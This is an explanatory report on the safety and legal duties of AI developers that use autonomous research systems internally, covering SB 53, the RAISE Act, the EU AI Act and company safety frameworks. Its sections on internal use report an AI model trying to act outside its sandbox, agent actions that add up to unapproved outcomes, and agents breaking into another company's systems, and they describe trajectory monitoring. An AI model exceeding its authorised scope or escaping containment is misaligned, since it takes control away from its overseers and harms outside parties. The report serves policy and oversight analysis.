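# Safety and governance duties of AI developers building autonomous research systems

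## What an autonomous research system is and why release rules miss it

An autonomous research system is an AI system that plans and carries out research tasks for hours or longer without a person directing each step. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), now use such systems in their main business of making better AI models. Safety checks on AI, however, have mostly centred on the launch of products to the public.

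Suppose a researcher at one of these companies wants to know whether a cheaper mix of training text would produce an equally good small language model. On Friday afternoon she types the question into the system, gives it a computer account and a fixed amount of processor time, and asks for an answer by Monday. The core of the system is a language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. Software around the model turns its output into commands, runs them on the computer and returns the results, which the model uses to produce the next command. This loop may run thousands of times over the three days, with nobody watching the system choose which folders to open or which files to delete. The system reads the team's earlier results, writes code and starts forty short training runs. When six of them crash at two in the morning, it repairs the fault. It then drops the mixes that do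 badly, uses the remaining processor time on the two best and writes a report.

A small vocabulary has grown up around such systems and the controls on them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | A model that its developer trains or uses to keep working on one objective over a very long sequence of actions |
| Internal use | Use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it; some companies call this internal deployment |
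| Authorised scope | The systems, data and actions that a person has permitted an autonomous system to use for a task |
| Misalignment | A model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developer and users did not intend |
| Trajectory-level monitoring | Review of a whole sequence of a system's actions, as opposed to a check of each action alone |
| AI-driven acceleration | The factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI capabilities, compared with the same developer working without it |
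| Recursive self-improvement | A process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human contribution |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards and decisions, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers extra safeguards or a formal decision when a model reaches it |
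| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting |
| Risk Report | Anthropic's periodic published assessment of catastrophic risk across its models, including those it uses only internally |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to internal models, data and staff |
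| Redaction right | A developer's contractual power to remove information from an outside evaluator's published report |

### Degrees of autonomy

The same model can fill different roles. As an assistant, it explains to the researcher why a run crashed, and she decides what to do about it. In the weekend example, it completes an assigned research task, in which she picks the question and judges the answer, and the system does the work in between. A system that set its own research direction would itself have decided that training text was worth a weekend's budget, and on Monday it would have moved on to whatever its results suggested next.

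Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a finer scale. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 2, the AI assists and a person reviews everything. At level 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks under close human direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. At level 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement.

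These ratings measure how independently a system carries out a task, not whether it chooses the task. A system could score 5 at monitoring training runs for faults but 1 at deciding what to work on, and so have no research agenda of its own. When OpenAI sorted its own agents' output using Epoch's list of tasks, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

### Where the companies place themselves

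eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines an automated research intern as a system that does well-defined research work under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". The 2028 system is still meant to "work under human supervision" while advancing both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims that people intend. The wording leaves open who would choose the direction of the work.

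The intern definition contains no success rate, so OpenAI itself judged whether its systems met it. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

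OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer estimates on 18 November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They still did not complete about two-thirds of the longer tasks without help, and even those tasks are well short of an intern's "few days". Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

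The November evidence on who chooses the ideas is thinner but perhaps more interesting. Infobae reports that the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

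Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype from September 2026, applies Epoch's scale to internal work records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the measured work is fully autonomous. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and August appears to be the latest reading. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its own threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It based that determination on the models it expects to build, not on current ones.

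However, the agents' share of the work does not measure their share of the progress. OpenAI warns that as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Both companies chose the measures, gathered the data and did the grading for their own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes outside knowledge of the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A partial exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit evaluator METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice that of a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

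### Use before release

A release rule requires the developer to test a product and decide whether to release it before the public gets it. By then an autonomous research system may have been working inside the company for months, and some models are never released. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company intends to keep for internal use only. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models of this kind were behind the acceleration that METR measured. Internal use is also extensive. By Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August.

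OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that, in the first half of that year, a long-horizon model it had opened to a limited group of staff behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. It argues that the episode supports limited, monitored use, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a fair argument against banning all internal use until testing is complete. But it also means that a new model first meets real conditions during internal use, with real access to the company's systems, and a rule that starts at launch does not cover that stage. The effects can also reach other companies, as they did in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

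### Actions that add up

In the weekend example, the system might open a shared folder that it has permission to read, copy a settings file from it and start a training run with those settings. If the settings charge the run to another team's budget, the sequence as a whole is outside the authorised scope. But each command is routine, so a filter that checks commands one at a time would not block any of them. OpenAI found in practice that steps which looked acceptable individually could lead to an outcome no one would have approved.

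Long runs also create other problems. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical barrier. The long-horizon model often kept trying, and it sometimes tried to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so by Sunday a system might no longer follow a limit that the researcher set on Friday. A model can pass many one-hour tests without anyone learning how it behaves on the third day of a run.

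OpenAI responded with trajectory-level monitoring, in which a monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When the company replayed earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The test was small, and OpenAI graded it itself. Still, unlike a single decision at launch, this kind of monitor works during the run.

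### Output that becomes the next model

The report that the researcher reads on Monday may contain a recipe for training text, and her company may use that recipe to train its next model. Any flaw in the recipe then passes into the new model before any release check on it. The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable.

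The difficulty begins well before that point. If AI does more of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build another. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, in the extreme case, Anthropic worries that initially rare misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood, and end in a loss of control. Human checking already lags at Anthropic, where code review by people now limits output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

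OpenAI gives reasons to expect a slower loop, naming computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as limits on the overall pace. It also argues that an automated researcher can work on safety as well as capability. Both points affect how much time people will have, but the check would still be in the wrong place, because a flawed recipe can enter a successor at any speed. Anthropic has since said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can audit this rule.

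### Safety frameworks and the meaning of "obligation"

The companies' main written response to severe risk is the safety framework. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. The first such policy appeared in September of that year. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. Usually, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and, if it reaches a set capability threshold, must add safeguards before going further. Frameworks can cover development as well as release. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. The OpenAI framework in force at that date required safeguards during development once a model reached the framework's highest threshold, whatever the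 plans for release.

Whether a developer *must* do any of this depends on what "must" means. A legal duty comes from a statute or regulation, and a public authority can enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A company can also make a public promise. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, though it decides when that condition holds. A careful developer arguably has further duties that no law requires and that it has not promised to meet, largely because it knows more than outsiders do. Most of the research happens inside the companies, so outsiders struggle to judge its pace, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown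 Calls* (2026) reproduces. Often only the developer can see a danger in time to act on it. But people disagree about what a careful developer should do, and no one has the authority to settle the question.

The same conduct can move from one category to another. OpenAI voluntarily publishes its research-automation figures and promises to continue, but it also argues that the law should require every frontier company to track such progress in public. Senate Bill 53 already gives part of a company's promise legal force by requiring the developer to comply with its published framework. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it unlawful for a company to lie about its compliance. Under either approach, the company still writes the text that binds it, and all twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for their own revision.

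## Finding which laws and promises bind the developer

Three statutes matter most to a developer working out its duties for an unreleased model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

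Suppose the company in the weekend example has offices in San Francisco and New York and earns $4 billion a year. It used 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train its most capable model, which only its own staff use. It also sells an older model to customers in the United States and Europe. All three laws apply to this company, but not all of them clearly apply to the unreleased model.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
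|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue trigger for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year | None |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Publish a safety framework, comply with it, and register | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks |
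| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for certain safety staff | None in the Act | Yes, under the EU's Whistleblower Directive |
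| Internal use | Covered expressly | Covered expressly | Covered partly |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The company comes under the Act when its training run begins, even if it never launches the product. Because the company and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, it is also a "large frontier developer". Only large developers have the duties that explicitly cover internal use.

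The Act is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
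- a model's evasion of control by its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so the definition can apply even if the public has no access to the model. An internal research agent that broke out of its sandbox and attacked a hospital network could qualify. A flaw that passes unnoticed from one model to its successor fits the definition less easily, because the damage must arise from a single incident.

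The safety framework that SB 53 requires must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, several of which apply to unreleased models. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering. It must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

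The company decides most of what its framework contains. SB 53 does not define "extensively", so the company can decide whether a pilot with fifty researchers counts. Neither California nor New York explicitly mandates specific tests (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), and SB 53 sets no level of risk at which internal use must stop. The legal force of the framework therefore depends on how precisely the company writes it. The Attorney General can check whether the company kept a promise to carry out a documented review before any new model gets access to the training cluster, but has little to check if the company promised only to review "as appropriate".

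The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule by writing to the office. The Act requires summaries of "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often the company's framework calls for assessments and how thorough they are.

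The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Under the enacted text, developers send them to the state, although Gluck's chart describes them as part of the transparency report that developers publish. The office will publish an annual digest of safety incidents from 2027, but the Act doesn't require one for the internal-use summaries.

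A developer has a separate duty to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but it does not include giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The company in the example could therefore let outside testers examine its internal model for a year without having to publish a report on it.

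Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $4 billion in annual revenue earns in a little over two hours. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost much more. Even so, the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of this size. A public finding that it had broken its own safety framework might deter it more.

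SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee proves in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

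SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who discovers that her agent left its authorised scope is probably not in this group. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Gluck says the protection extends to contractors, but the statutory definition includes only employees.

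### New York

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The rewrite also adopted California's revenue test for large developers.

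The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January print of the rewrite, lists the same ten subjects for the framework and uses the same words about internal use. The company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks "handles" might modestly raise the expectation of real implementation, but that the difference may have no practical effect.

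New York gives its regulator more control over the internal-use summaries than California does. A company needs the regulator's agreement to send them less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own reasonable schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance specifies quarterly deadlines. The regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

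New York requires large developers to register, which SB 53 does not, and the requirement also covers unreleased models. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's main owners and three points of contact. The developer must also pay a share of the office's running costs. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal, though a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the requirement against unregistered companies. A new evaluation centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks.

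The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If only the company's San Francisco staff used the model, on computers outside New York, the company could argue that the Act did not cover the model. That argument would be much weaker once researchers in the New York office began using it. The Act has no whistleblower section, so those researchers would have to rely on New York's general labour law for protection.

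The federal government may challenge both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order does not repeal a state statute, so a developer cannot safely treat it as permission to ignore one. However, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Illinois will have a similar law from the start of 2027, which will also require independent audits.

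### The European Union

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks can come from developing and using a model as well as from selling it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators.

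It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model that the company never sells. They fall on companies that place models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

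If the company uses its internal model only for research, the company has a good argument that the Act doesn't cover the model. The argument is weaker if the model writes code or produces training data for the product the company sells in Europe, because a regulator could then call the internal process essential to that product. The recitals guide interpretation but are not binding like the articles, so only a decision by the Commission or the EU's courts would settle the point.

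Companies can voluntarily follow the AI Act's Code of Practice to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models that carry systemic risk. A company that follows this chapter writes a safety and security framework and a report on each model it puts on the market. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also updates a report if the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because integrating the model into OpenAI's own systems has materially increased risk. A change in internal use can therefore lead to a new assessment of a model already on the market, which is the clearest way the European rules partly cover internal use.

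European penalties are also much larger. For the company in the example, 3% of turnover would be $120 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations, and the directive protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees.

### How OpenAI turns the law into policy

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It does not mention the RAISE Act, though OpenAI presents its list of laws as incomplete.

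OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment and safeguards to models that it has released to outsiders. Most important for internal use, it extends them to that use only "in some cases", which the framework does not identify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Under SB 53, that is just one example of a risk from internal use. If an employee used an unreleased model to design a biological weapon, this would be a catastrophic risk from internal use under SB 53, but OpenAI's stated scope seems to leave it out because the model would not have circumvented any oversight.

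OpenAI also lists protections for unreleased model weights and controls against insider threats, which could help in the rogue employee case. It says it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that risk assessment "may take place" during development. But its only firm commitment is that it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. It does not commit as clearly to stop using such a model internally.

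The narrow wording gives OpenAI some legal protection, because the Attorney General cannot penalise it for breaking a commitment that its framework does not contain. But SB 53 also penalises failure to publish a compliant document, and the state could argue that a framework with an unexplained "in some cases" does not describe how OpenAI manages internal use in general. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires it to describe its approach but lets it choose that approach. The text of SB 53 gives some support to both arguments.

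OpenAI also keeps a second document, the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls this document the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. In December 2025, it also contained OpenAI's promise of safeguards during development. OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so that law probably does not require it to follow everything in the Preparedness Framework. A regulator might disagree, because OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices.

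This division is defensible. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI can revise it as the science changes. If companies could be fined for breaking every ambitious promise, they might promise less. But the Governance Framework is the better starting point for a reader who wants to know what a state can enforce against OpenAI, even though the Preparedness Framework may contain the stronger promises.

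Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the Irish company. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", known as the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* outlines a four-point plan for independent audits and robust internal controls, and describes the US approach as self-regulatory. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control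 Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding".

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA (2026), which quotes the White House statement, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for controls that monitor the alignment of their models and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Because this is only an aim, a company whose committee first met in March would not clearly have broken the agreement.

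The wording that CNA quotes does not limit any of this to released models. Controls on which systems a model can reach are also most useful inside a company, where agents work next to training code and unreleased weights. As written, the Accord may therefore cover more internal use than OpenAI's framework does. But the published milestones set dates without specifying what the minimum standards must contain, how independent the auditor must be or whether the public will see any findings, so a company could meet every deadline with weak controls.

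### When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads people about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and also forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The RAISE Act contains the same prohibitions. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor under the Accord, California could try to penalise the announcement, even though the Accord itself has no penalty.

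Under these provisions, a company can still withdraw a promise. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, and a company that openly withdraws a promise has not lied about it. If the promise was in its safety framework, both states give the company 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Outsiders may therefore learn that the company has dropped a safeguard only after the fact.

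Consumer-protection law could also apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. It settled such charges against Facebook in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to resolve charges that it had violated the resulting order. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. These cases concerned services that people used, and it would be harder to show that a promise about an unreleased research model affects anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription.

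Investors may have a better legal claim, because a serious accident or a halt in training could reduce the value of their shares. Securities law forbids both private and listed companies from making materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission obtained $400,000 in penalties from two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about their use of AI. Again, the statements were about products, not safety procedures.

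Courts have also been reluctant to treat general statements of principle as fraud. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's breach of the company's ethics code, because the code was aspirational. By that reasoning, a company can probably say "we put safety first" with little legal risk. But investors could sue over a factual claim such as "every model passes a security review before our staff use it" if it were false and important enough to affect the share price. The consumer and securities cases above did not test promises about internal use, though California's suit against OpenAI may bring some clarity.

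### The example company's position

The table shows how these rules apply to the company's internal model in January 2027, assuming that staff in both offices use the model and that the company signed the Accord.

| Matter | Status | What applies to the internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework that covers internal use | Law | California and New York both require the company to publish the framework and comply with it |
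| Review the risks before extensive internal use | Law, but the company writes the rule | It must describe a review process and follow it; neither state defines "extensive" |
| Run a particular safety test before staff get access | Promise, if the company has made one | Neither state names a test; if the framework does, both states can enforce it |
| Tell the state about risk assessments of internal use | Law | Confidential summaries go to both states, quarterly by default |
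| Publish a report on this model | Nothing applies | The duty begins when a third party gets the model, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it |
| Register as a developer | Law | New York only |
| Meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk | Probably nothing applies | The answer could change if the model becomes essential to a product on sale in Europe |
| Protect safety staff who report a danger | Law | SB 53 in California; general labour law in New York |
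| Hire an external auditor | Promise | The Accord's deadline was 31 December 2026 |
| Have a board committee review compliance | Promise, in the form of an aim | The Accord's target is 31 January 2027 |
| Stop internal use if the risk becomes too high | Promise, if the company has made one | Neither state sets a stopping point; if the framework does, both states can enforce it |
| Be truthful about catastrophic risk | Law | California and New York both prohibit materially misleading statements |

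Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If the company gave one American customer access to the model for ordinary work, it would have to publish a transparency report by the time access began. A sale to a European customer would largely settle whether the EU's duties apply.

Revenue matters just as much, because neither state would require a safety framework or internal-use summaries from a laboratory with the same model but only $400 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A laboratory that keeps its best models to itself may have little to sell, so the revenue test could exempt developers whose risks come almost entirely from internal use.

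## Setting capability thresholds for automated research

California and New York leave each company to set its own capability threshold for automated research. The company in the weekend example might set its threshold at a system that can do a junior researcher's whole job, or at one that doubles how fast the company's models improve.

A threshold is only useful if people can tell when a model has reached it. "Dangerous research ability" is too vague, because two employees could read the same logs and disagree about whether a model has it. The threshold also has to name a safeguard, or the company will still have to decide how to respond once a model reaches it. And it has to come early enough for the company to build the safeguard before it is needed.

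Building a safeguard can take months. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, seven and a half months later and ahead of schedule. If AI progress were running at twice its normal pace, that period would bring fifteen months' worth of progress. A company that started work only after the pace had doubled would be protecting much stronger models with old safeguards.

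### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, had a threshold for early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running on its own, but none for AI research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of that threshold as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. The tasks were placeholders that Anthropic later replaced. In October 2024, the company concluded that this level of ability did not require stricter safeguards. It kept the level as a prompt for more testing and added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development.

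By May 2025 the research threshold had two levels, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold gain within one year, or about two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that during that period the computing power behind the leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

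At the lower level, Anthropic required its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights against criminals and other non-state attackers. It also required a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The written case was probably more important, because Anthropic thought the main danger at this level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft. At the upper level, security also had to protect against attacks by states.

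The 2025 policy also had an earlier checkpoint, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. As long as a model could not, Anthropic could rule out both levels. By the time a model could, Anthropic aimed to have the ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place.

The lower level was hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the level and the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. The new threshold was the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which is close to the old upper level. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds, but did not add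 any for automated research.

Readers noticed that the new wording could mean AI doubling either the progress of the models or the productivity of the researchers. If researchers write experiments twice as fast but still have to run them on the same processors, their productivity may have doubled while progress has hardly changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, specifies progress in aggregate capabilities. For example, if models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in training compute, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase, because two ninefold steps fit into one year.

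Version 3.1 also changed the baseline for measuring progress from 2018–2024 to the pace Anthropic expected without significant help from AI. Models would now also reach the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic described the update as minor on its website, but conceded in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

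Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, and AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Under version 3.1, Anthropic might have had to count this as crossing the threshold. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues, whereas in April it only had to be possible. The July wording is stricter, because any acceleration that meets it would also have met the April wording, but not the reverse.

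The Risk Report of August 2026 describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after that change. Its early-warning level is the doubling itself, which Anthropic, in a passage that thezvi quotes, calls a "potential early warning" of much faster progress, in which AI gains a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. How early the warning comes depends on the starting pace. If models normally gain a factor of nine each year, doubling the pace gives 81, well short of that range. But if they gain a factor of 35, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, doubling gives more than 1,000, so the warning would come only as progress entered the range.

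The wording may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic is considering updating its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans for the automated-research threshold are to:

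- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for its models
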